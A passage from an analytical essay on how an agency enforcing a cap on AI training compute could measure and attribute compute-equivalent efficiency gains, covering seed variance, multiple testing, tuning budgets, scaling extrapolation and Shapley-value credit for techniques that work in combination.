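| 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7 | 28 |

The comparison takes more runs at a lower loss because the same gain produces a smaller drop in loss, and each run also uses more compute. Reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the 192 runs in the most demanding case would use almost 8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the largest single training run that the MIRI agreement would allow. The number of runs also depends on the scaling law. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small models, telling a gain of 1.05 from one of 1.10 at a loss of 3.0 would take 14 or 56 runs per method instead of 4 or 15.

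A threshold of 2 avoids most of these problems. At a loss of 3.0, a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.01 nats corresponds to 2.5% to 5% of the baseline's compute, so chance affects the outcome only for methods close to the threshold.

An agency can save compute by training one large set of baseline runs and reusing the results. With 50 baseline runs on file, each new method would need 9 runs instead of 15, or 2 instead of 4. MLPerf's extra reference runs serve a similar purpose. But an error in the shared baseline affects every decision. For example, a bug that slowed the baseline by 10% would add about 10% to every measured gain.

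If the new method's results vary more than the baseline's, the sum of the two variances replaces 2s² in the formula. For a method with a standard deviation of 0.036, like the Universal Transformer, researchers would need about 96 runs of the method and 96 of the baseline to tell a gain of 1.05 from one of 1.10. Researchers could therefore make a method harder to classify by making it unstable.

### What happens when hundreds of techniques are tested?

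The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* would restrict any improvement, however small. If an agency enforced it using a test with a 5% false positive rate, and tested 300 techniques that had no effect, it would wrongly restrict about 15. A higher threshold reduces the problem, because a technique with no effect is very unlikely to look like a gain of 2.

Chance produces larger apparent gains when researchers pick the best of several results. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats around a baseline of 3.0, the best of ten runs of an unchanged recipe will typically show an apparent gain of about 1.08. If a laboratory tries 300 useless changes once each, the best will typically show an apparent gain of about 1.15. The law should therefore require a final measurement with new seeds after the researchers have chosen which version to submit.

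Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modifications of the transformer with one baseline. With 19 tests and a 5% risk of error in each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62% if no modification has any effect. Six modifications seemed to improve average accuracy. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, only two of the six remained significant: Softpick, which changes how the model distributes its attention, and HybridNorm, which changes where it rescales its internal numbers. A more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results, left five.

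Even these two gains may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues trained HybridNorm only once at this size, and they estimated the normal variation from three baseline runs but treated the estimate as exact. An ordinary t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate, gives HybridNorm a p-value of about 0.11, meaning that a method with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time. The evidence for Softpick is stronger, with three runs and a p-value of 0.0053, but a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons raises that to 0.10. Both methods may well help, but this experiment would be weak evidence of it in court.

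The Bonferroni correction protects researchers from false positives, but it also makes real gains harder to detect. Suppose the agency tests 300 techniques with 4 runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.005 nats. At a threshold of 1.05, it would detect a method with a gain of 1.10 about 83% of the time without the correction, but only 17% of the time with it. To detect that method 80% of the time with the correction, the agency would need 12 runs per method.

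A better approach is to test every technique at the 5% level, then retest those flagged as exceeding the threshold, using new seeds for both methods. Among 300 techniques with gains exactly at the threshold, the first test would flag about 15, and the second would flag fewer than one of those on average. The agency would still catch about 69% of techniques with a gain of 1.10, and it would need extra runs only for techniques flagged by the first test.

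### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Some measured gains will be too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. The law could treat such work as unrestricted unless the government proves that the gain exceeds the threshold, or as restricted unless the researchers prove that it doesn't. The following table assumes 4 runs per method, a standard deviation of 0.01 nats and 95% confidence in each direction.

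| Threshold | Baseline loss | Researchers can prove it is lower if they measure | Government can prove it is higher if it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.0 | below 1.04 | above 1.17 |
| 2 | 3.0 | below 1.88 | above 2.13 |
| 2 | 2.2 | below 1.70 | above 2.36 |

If a measured gain falls between the two values, whether the research counts as restricted depends on who has the burden of proof. With a threshold of 1.1, the upper value is about 1.17, which is the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for SwiGLU.

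The burden of proof also affects how carefully researchers measure. If the government has to prove that a gain is too large, researchers benefit from submitting a few noisy runs, because uncertainty makes that harder to prove. If researchers have to prove that the gain is small enough, they have a reason to run more seeds, but a university group may not be able to afford them. The government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the runs.

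The two-threshold system discussed earlier, with monitoring above 1.5 and a ban above 2, allows a compromise. Researchers would have to accept monitoring unless they could show that the gain was below 1.5, while the government would have to prove a gain above 2 before it could ban the work. Monitoring a harmless project is a much smaller mistake than banning it, so it makes sense to require less evidence for monitoring.

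### Tuning can matter more than chance

Poor tuning can double the compute needed to reach a given result, while variation between random seeds usually changes it by a few percent. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a recipe from GPT-3 that many papers use to compare new optimizers with AdamW, the standard one. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters.

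To make a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. Their models had between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and they trained them on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The tuning had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. They repeated this until no change helped. For AdamW, the search covered eight settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero.
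2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with model size or data, and tuned only those in six more expensive combinations.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they did a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 nats of the best result.

The researchers then calculated how many times as much text AdamW would need to match each optimizer's loss at the same model size. This ratio is close to a compute-equivalent gain.

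| Optimizer | Gain claimed in earlier work | Gain for models up to 520 million parameters | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | below about 1.2 | not measured |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not measured |

Wen and colleagues found no optimizer with a gain above 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining gain no longer improved average benchmark accuracy. They mainly compared how much training text each optimizer needed, so the gain might be smaller still under a law that counts operations. Muon and Soap do extra calculations at each step, which can add up to about 10% even in a good implementation.

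The earlier claim for Soap, whose developers had tuned their baseline separately, came closest to the new measurement. Sophia's developers had also tuned the baseline's learning rate, but their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. An inspector who checked only whether the developers had tuned the baseline would have missed this problem.

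Using identical settings for both methods does not ensure a fair comparison, because different optimizers work best with different settings. Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory, needed a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. In one experiment, doubling the Soap optimizer's learning rate from its best value eliminated Soap's lead over Mars, another optimizer. Stopping runs early can also give the wrong ranking, because one optimizer may lead for most of training and then fall behind as the learning rate declines.

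Careful researchers can still disagree about which optimizer is better. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars, but Semenov and colleagues found the opposite in a benchmark published at about the same time. Wen's team attributes most of the difference to batch size, since Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, which favor optimizers that average out noise. According to Wen's team, the results of AlgoPerf, a competition that compares optimizers in a range of settings, were closer to its own than to Semenov's. The AlgoPerf results showed that Muon's general approach and a form of momentum that reduces noise both speed up training.

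Chance can affect the tuning itself. If the variation between seeds in Wen's experiments was similar to the 0.005 nats that Narang's team measured, some of the changes that lowered the loss by just over 0.003 nats probably did so by luck. This shouldn't matter much for a threshold of 2, but it would make a claimed gain of 1.05 unreliable even after an unusually thorough search.

### Improvements that did not carry over

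Many published improvements disappear when other researchers test them. Narang and colleagues reimplemented dozens of transformer modifications in one codebase and tested them on several language tasks. Most of the modifications did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were minor changes such as SwiGLU, had been developed in the same codebase, or made the model larger or slower.

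The team asked the creators of 12 techniques to review its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct, so faulty code probably does not explain most of the failures. Poor tuning is a more plausible explanation, because the team deliberately used the same settings for nearly all the modifications. But it argued that a useful improvement should not depend much on the settings, and that if tuning were the main problem, more modifications would have succeeded by luck.

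To test this explanation, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the original configuration. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Tuning closed more than half of the gap, though part of the improvement came from making the model slightly larger.

Five years later, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues gave a similar result with newer modifications and models about five times as large. Of the 19 modifications, six appeared to be improvements, seven made little measurable difference, and six reduced accuracy by an amount that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. Two of the worst failures would have been hard to detect from loss alone. Sigmoid Attention, which replaces the usual way of dividing attention between words, had a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline's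 but scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks. SSMax, another change to attention, had a loss 3% higher and scored 6 points lower.

These results don't establish that the failed modifications are harmless. Zhao and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for every method and tested a selection of techniques, not a random sample. They also simplified HyperConnections, which adds extra paths between layers, because their shared code didn't support the full version. The simplified version scored 2 points below the baseline, although the technique's creators had reported good results with the full version in a much larger model.

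To find out what a method makes possible, the agency has to test a complete and well-tuned version, because a method that is hard to tune becomes as useful as any other once somebody publishes the right settings. Expecting a good method to work without special tuning makes sense for an engineer deciding what to adopt, but it is less suitable for a law that restricts dangerous research.

### How tuning changes a method's legal status

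With a poorly tuned baseline, harmless work can appear to exceed the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues first tested LSTMs with the recommended dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing the data. With so much training text, memorization was hardly a risk, and removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By a rough extrapolation of the curve they fitted to LSTMs, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. An agency that copied the recommended settings into its baseline could have credited the next project with an eightfold gain just for removing dropout.

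Restricted work can appear harmless if the new method is poorly tuned. Suppose a method has a true gain of 2.4 when it and the baseline are both well tuned, but its developers use a learning rate that wastes a third of their compute. They will measure a gain of 1.6, and the work will remain legal under a threshold of 2.

Once a law is in force, reported gains may be too small rather than too large. Researchers now benefit from reporting large gains, so they have little reason to improve the baseline. Under a restriction, they would benefit from reporting small gains, so they would have little reason to tune the new method, even if none of them meant to deceive the agency. The agency therefore shouldn't assume that gains reported under the law will shrink on closer inspection just because those in optimizer papers did.

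### An equal tuning budget

The simplest safeguard is to give both methods the same amount of compute for tuning. Gundlach and colleagues did something close to this for the learning rate. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, using 5% of the recommended training text for each trial. They then fitted a parabola to the losses to estimate the best learning rate at each width. The eight trials at each width together used about 40% as much compute as one full run.

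An equal tuning budget prevents a laboratory from comparing the best of 100 versions of its own method with a single version of the baseline. It also makes the compute needed predictable and gives outsiders a procedure they can repeat. But short trials can favor settings that do well early and badly later, as Wen's results show, and a search over learning rates leaves other settings untuned. The final comparison still has to use full runs with new seeds, since the best trial probably did well partly by chance.

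Equal compute doesn't guarantee equally good tuning. A method with eight important settings needs a longer search than a method with one. In Wen's study, four of AdamW's settings had to change with scale, but only the learning rate did for Muon. Whoever chooses the range of values to search can also influence the result. If the search for Lion had stopped at a weight decay of 0.2, no amount of compute would have found the best value of 0.6.

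The baseline also benefits from years of earlier work. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took many years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that other architectures might need similar effort. They do not rule out undiscovered "golden" settings that would substantially reduce the gains they measured. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was much worse than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, for training transformers, but a later study found only a very small difference with the right settings. A new method's gain could likewise rise from 1.6 when the agency tests it to 2.4 after two years of work by other researchers.

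An agency could look for signs that a new method is undertuned by measuring its gain with two tuning budgets, one perhaps four times the other. If the gain is 1.6 with both, the search has probably found most of the benefit. If it rises from 1.6 to 1.9, the agency should treat 1.9 as a lower bound and keep the work under monitoring. The agency should also tune its baseline thoroughly before publishing it. Otherwise, the larger budget might improve the baseline more than the new method, and the measured gain would fall for reasons unrelated to the research.

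Even then, somebody may later find settings that raise a lawful method above the threshold. Punishing the researchers who invented the method would be unfair, because they could not have known this and their work passed the official test. Treating the search for better settings as a separate project with its own gain would be more reasonable. In the example above, the new settings raise the gain from 1.6 to 2.4, which makes the method 1.5 times as efficient, so the agency would assess the settings as a gain of 1.5.

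## Does a gain found in small experiments hold in large training runs?

A laboratory could repeat a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP a million times with the compute for one run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI agreement. Small tests therefore let it use many seeds and tune both methods well, but they don't show how a method performs at the cap. Some gains stay the same as compute grows, while others grow, shrink or turn into losses.

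### Constant, growing and shrinking gains

A method that follows a scaling law appears as a straight, downward-sloping line when its loss, minus the lowest loss any model could reach, is plotted against training compute with both axes logarithmic. The baseline and the new method each have a line, and the horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the gain is constant, the lines are parallel. A method that halves the compute needed at 10¹⁸ FLOP also halves it at 10²⁴, so a test at any scale measures the gain correctly. If the gain grows, the new method's line is steeper, so a method that is barely better than the baseline at small scale, or even worse, can be much better at large scale. If the gain shrinks, the new method's line is shallower, and the baseline eventually overtakes it.

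The slopes determine how quickly the gain changes. If the baseline's loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) and the new method's as C^(−b), the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). Estimates of yearly progress often assume parallel lines (a = b). Ho, Denain and colleagues made a similar assumption for their capability index and left testing it to future work.

### The transformer's growing advantage

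To test whether a gain stays the same as compute grows, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each architecture, they fitted a line to the best loss at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward. The slope was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

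The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. The gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels comes from extending the same lines. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the translation results in the original transformer paper, which is the same order of magnitude.

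Only the first of Gundlach's three figures lies well within the range the experiments tested. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND approximation, but the fitted line implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the loss at which the gain is 29. The team's estimates for 2023 assume 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25% while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total gain between the LSTM and the models of 2023, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error in each slope was at most 0.001, but that figure doesn't include error from poor tuning.

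The same team built an older style of transformer by undoing later changes to the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. Its slope was 0.089, so its line was nearly parallel to the modern transformer's. Together, the four changes gave a gain of 1.33 at small scale, and the team considers gains of this kind constant across scales.

Nearly parallel lines can still end up far apart. With slopes of 0.089 and 0.093, the gain rises by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 1.33 at 10¹⁵ FLOP would become about 3 at 10²⁴. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is unreliable, but it shows how a seemingly negligible difference in slope could push a method's gain past a threshold of 2.

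### A gain that first falls and then rises

A gain can also grow without following a straight line, and the Chinchilla correction is an example. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for its gain from the original Chinchilla constants and the 2020 advice that it replaced. The formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
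| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A laboratory that tested the correction at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would conclude that it was useless and got worse with more compute. Extending a straight line through those three results on logarithmic axes gives a gain of about 0.4 at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the formula gives 18. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice partly to the small models it was based on.

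### Techniques that hurt small models

Sanderson and colleagues divided techniques into those that help at every scale and those that need a lot of compute. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. Two of the techniques change attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating tokens (words or parts of words) to one another. Multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory, and sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones.

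| Technique | Expected to help | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | At every scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | At every scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | At every scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | With more compute | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | With more compute | 0.52 | 0.96 |

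One group of techniques that Sanderson and colleagues tested made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient, so a cap on compute would not stop all progress. The attention techniques made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one, which the researchers take as a sign that the gains from these techniques grow with compute.

This is weak evidence about scale. The larger model had only about twice as many parameters and trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison covers roughly a doubling of compute. Over that range, the combination whose gain should have stayed constant lost almost half of it. The larger model's figures also conflict with the paper's definition of gain, under which both attention techniques should have gains of at least 1 because they reached a lower final loss than the baseline. Sparse attention reached 3.418 nats, compared with 3.542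 for the baseline. That is almost as low as rotary encoding, which has a reported gain of 1.35.

### Gains that shrink

The advantage of filtering training data can shrink as models grow, as Wen and colleagues found with newer optimizers. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the text. At 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat models trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million or more, it beat the models trained on all five after enough passes through the data.

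This reversal takes more compute when the collection of text is larger. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a full collection of 240 trillion, where training on everything might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a million times the MIRI cap, so a developer who had all that text and stayed under the cap would still benefit from filtering it. A developer with much less text could reach the reversal without exceeding the cap.

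Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments over a wider range of compute than Sanderson's, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the top of that range, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a gain of 12, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 model recipe gave a gain of only 3.7. The experimenters warn that better data may matter less for large models, and that some recipe improvements may help only at larger scales. A law that relied on small tests could therefore be too strict about data and too lenient about architecture.

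### What a cap on compute does to testing

Small tests may miss the most consequential methods. The Chinchilla correction, for example, shows no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Reasoning training may also depend on scale, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute. Larger tests would reveal more, but they use the compute that the agreement restricts.

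Developers who obey the cap train at or below 10²⁴ FLOP, so experiments within the cap can measure any gain that matters for their models. A method that helps only at 10²⁶ FLOP can't make those models more capable. It could still help a secret project with more compute, or any developer if the agreement collapsed, but no experiment within the cap can measure that gain directly.

Forethought argues that the case for restricting research is weaker if gains from better methods grow with compute. If past methods worked mainly because developers kept adding compute, a cap on compute would slow progress even without research controls. Gundlach's estimates support this, since a decade of better methods may have produced only about a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The same argument suggests that governments would struggle if they restricted only research and let compute grow, because even a poor implementation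 of a method like the transformer would stand out at large scale.

But past research may be a poor guide to research under a compute cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs *because* compute was growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Restrictions on research would then matter more than past experience suggests, and small tests would detect more of the important methods.

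### Extrapolating from several sizes

A law could require researchers to measure the gain at several sizes, fit a curve and report the predicted gain at the reference compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues used this method in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) with mixture-of-experts models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained over 300 models and found that the gain over dense transformers rises with compute as a power law. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP.

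Tian and colleagues checked the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, yet the mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss. This confirmed their curve at a scale well beyond their search for good training settings, which had stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But it was only one check, and other estimates differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant gain of 2, while a study cited by Forethought reported a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

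A fitted curve can prove much more when the experiments cover a wider range of sizes. Suppose a method has a gain of 1.2 at 10¹⁶ FLOP that rises by 8% with each tenfold increase in compute, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3%. The predicted gain at 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.2 in both rows below, but only the longer series shows that the gain there exceeds 2.

| Sizes tested, one per tenfold step | 95% interval for the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
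|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP | 2.1 to 2.4 |

These intervals assume that the line stays straight, an assumption the Chinchilla correction does not make. Regulators should therefore require at least one test within a factor of 100 of the reference compute. If the reference is 10²⁴ FLOP, the test must use at least 10²² FLOP. A run of that size takes 100 H100 chips a little over a day, by Scher's figures, which a company can afford but many university groups probably cannot.

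If the interval around the estimated gain includes the threshold, the agency could monitor the research and ask for a larger test before banning it. Using only the central estimate would ignore the uncertainty. If the agency instead used only the upper end, it could ban harmless methods because researchers had measured them poorly.

### Supervised tests near the cap

If it is uncertain how a method's gain extrapolates, the agency could run the comparison at the cap. A baseline run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days. Testing whether the new method matches it with half the compute would take another six days. Such tests are practical for a few methods a year but not for hundreds.

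Such a test could help the developers it is meant to restrain. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that access to large-scale compute is a major research advantage because it lets a laboratory confirm which methods work. A supervised test would give a developer that confirmation without needing that access. The agency could limit the harm by keeping the trained model and reporting only whether the gain exceeded the threshold, but the developer would still learn that a banned method is worth pursuing.

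Tests at the cap may also be unnecessary in most cases. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, and thinks these probably provide enough information to identify promising methods. If so, an agency could learn most of what it needs from runs of that size. Testing above the cap would be harder to justify, because the agency would have to train a model that the agreement prohibits as too dangerous.

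### Presumptions for certain kinds of change

The law could instead presume that the gains from certain kinds of change grow with compute. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that the compute-dependent techniques they studied all seemed to involve attention, though they warn that this may be a coincidence. The law could treat new attention mechanisms as restricted until large-scale tests show otherwise, and accept small-scale tests for activation functions and learning-rate schedules.

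The pattern has clear exceptions. Mixture of experts usually replaces the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and leaves attention alone. The Chinchilla correction changes no component of the model. A presumption about attention would have missed both and restricted many attention techniques that never prove useful. Researchers could also evade it by relabeling their work, as they could with a topic list.

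A presumption makes more sense for deciding how much testing a method needs. A new learning-rate schedule might need tests across a hundredfold range of compute, while a new architecture or a new rule for dividing compute might need a 10,000-fold range. If the agency put a method in the wrong category, it could ask for more tests without reversing a ban.

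## How is a gain divided among techniques that work only in combination?

If one technique doubles efficiency and another triples it, researchers usually assume they give a sixfold gain together. Techniques interact when their joint gain differs from this product. The joint gain is smaller if they partly do the same job, and larger if each makes the other more useful. A law that restricts techniques based on their individual gains could therefore permit two that have little effect separately but produce a large gain when combined.

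### What the gap between 7.9 and 21.7 means

Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption that separate gains multiply by comparing a modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the gains of the individual changes predicted a joint gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They found a similar gap for the four changes that separate the modern transformer from their older-style one, where the separate gains multiply to 3.55 but the joint gain was 1.33. Undoing only the newer encoding of word order removed a gain of 1.44, more than undoing all four changes together.

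The team measured the separate gains by removing one component at a time from a finished recipe, which it compares to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run far worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test can exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that improvements combine to less than their product, but the same numbers could come from techniques that work better together. Suppose A and B give gains of a and b when each is added alone to the baseline, and a gain of G when both are added. Removing A from the pair leaves B, so the gain measured by removing A is G/b. Likewise, the gain measured by removing B is G/a. The product of these is G²/(ab), which is larger than G exactly when G is larger than ab. So for two techniques, if multiplying the removal gains overestimates the joint gain,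 multiplying the addition gains must underestimate it. This doesn't always hold for three or more techniques, but it makes the gap between the product of the removal gains and the joint gain weak evidence that new techniques will yield less than expected when researchers add them to a baseline.

Sanderson and colleagues added techniques to a baseline, and the product of the individual gains was close to the joint gain. In their smaller model, the gains from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65, and the joint gain was 3.48. In the larger model, the product was 1.92 and the joint gain was 1.80. Chance could explain differences this small.

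Some of the gap in Gundlach's results may come from how the team measured the gains. It took the joint gains from fitted scaling curves but the separate gains from individual training runs. When it used individual runs for the joint gains too, it got gains of 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. The step from the LSTM to the older transformer is then a gain of 5.9/2.7, or about 2.2, and multiplying the gains gives a prediction of 3.55 × 2.2, or about 7.8. This is about a third higher than the measured gain, whereas the prediction in the main result was too high by a factor of 2.7.

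### Techniques that help or duplicate each other

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a gate, a small learned filter that scales down parts of the attention layer's output. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, with and without the gate, at two learning rates. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

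| Configuration | Perplexity | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.421 | 33.0% | 52.0% |
| Doubled learning rate | 9.195 | 15.2% | 44.3% |
| Gate | 7.288 | 32.4% | 52.4% |
| Both | 7.325 | 36.6% | 54.5% |

On mathematics, neither the gate nor the higher learning rate helped by itself, but together they raised the score by 3.6 points. On perplexity, however, the gate did slightly better without the higher rate. In a longer experiment with a trillion tokens, the baseline failed to train at the higher rate, while the gated model's perplexity fell from 7.101 to 7.078. This drop of about 0.003 nats is less than the variation between seeds that Narang's team measured. There is strong evidence that the gate lets a model tolerate a higher learning rate, but the evidence that the higher rate then makes the model much better is weaker and depends on noisy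 benchmarks.

An agency that tuned every configuration separately would not see an interaction here. It would choose the lower learning rate for the baseline and whichever rate worked best for the gated model, then credit the whole difference to the gate. Other interactions may also disappear once testers tune properly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models did consistently better only after the team raised the weight decay, which for the largest models meant more than 30 times the usual value.

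Techniques can also duplicate each other. Kim and colleagues improved a model by ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained models, and by self-distillation, which trains a new model on text written by an earlier one of the same design. According to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the benefits of these two methods don't combine. Training on rephrased documents, however, adds to the benefit of ensembling, lowering the loss by at least 0.12 beyond the best that ensembling could achieve on the original text.

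Whether techniques interact can depend on the baseline. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports that, in a transformer with a billion parameters, two refinements to the Muon optimizer each gave a perplexity of 13.64 alone and 13.58 together. In Gated DeltaNet, an architecture whose form of attention takes less compute, each refinement still helped alone, but their benefits were no longer additive.

### Ways to divide the gain

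Suppose techniques A and B each have a gain of 1.0 (no improvement) when used alone, but a gain of 2.0 when used together, and the threshold is 1.5. Whether the law restricts either technique depends on how it assigns credit for the combined gain.

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each to the baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| Remove each from the pair | 2.0 | 2.0 | Both |
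| Add A, then B | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
| Add B, then A | 2.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Shapley value | 1.41 | 1.41 | Neither |

When two techniques work only in combination, adding each one alone to the baseline shows no gain, while removing each one from the pair counts the gain twice. Adding them in sequence counts the gain once but attributes all of it to the technique added last, because the first has no effect alone. Two laboratories could therefore test the same techniques in different orders and reach opposite conclusions about which one is illegal.

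The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide what a coalition earns, averages the credit over every possible order. Gains multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms. If A comes first, it contributes ln 1 = 0 and B contributes ln 2. If B comes first, the contributions are reversed. Each technique's average is (ln 2)/2, which corresponds to a gain of √2, or about 1.41. For k techniques, the share of technique i is

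φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other techniques, |S| is the number of techniques in the set, and v(S) is the logarithm of its joint gain. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the techniques in S come before i. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses the same formula to decide how much to compress each layer of a transformer.

When the Shapley shares are converted back into gains, they always multiply to the joint gain. But in the example, the pair exceeds 1.5 and neither share reaches it, so a law that restricted only individual techniques would permit both. The problem gets worse with more techniques. If eight techniques work only when all are used together, each receives the eighth root of the joint gain, so together they could make training 25 times as efficient without any share reaching 1.5.

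Duplicates cause the opposite problem for removal tests. If A and B each give a gain of 1.8 alone and only 1.8 together, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a credit of 1.0. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system that recommends AI models for a task, reports this pattern in its own design. A model's name and its description each helped the system considerably, but they overlapped so much that their importance showed up in Shapley values and not in removal tests.

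Shapley values can also be misleading when a technique is harmful alone. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, the gate and the doubled learning rate together lowered the loss by about 0.013 nats, but the gate's Shapley value is 0.123 nats, more than nine times as much. Half of the calculation measures how much the gate improves a model damaged by the higher learning rate, although no competent engineer would train that model.

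The shares also depend on what counts as one technique. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes its method as two mechanisms, one that changes the model's input and one that changes what it predicts. Each helps alone, and the two together help more. If an agency counted A in the earlier example as two necessary techniques instead of one, B's share would fall from 1.41 to 1.26. Counting this way could also encourage researchers to split their work on purpose.

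### The cost of testing every combination

To calculate Shapley values exactly, an agency has to train a model with every combination of techniques. Each technique is either present or absent, so k techniques require 2^k configurations: 4 for two techniques, 1,024 for ten, and over a million for twenty.

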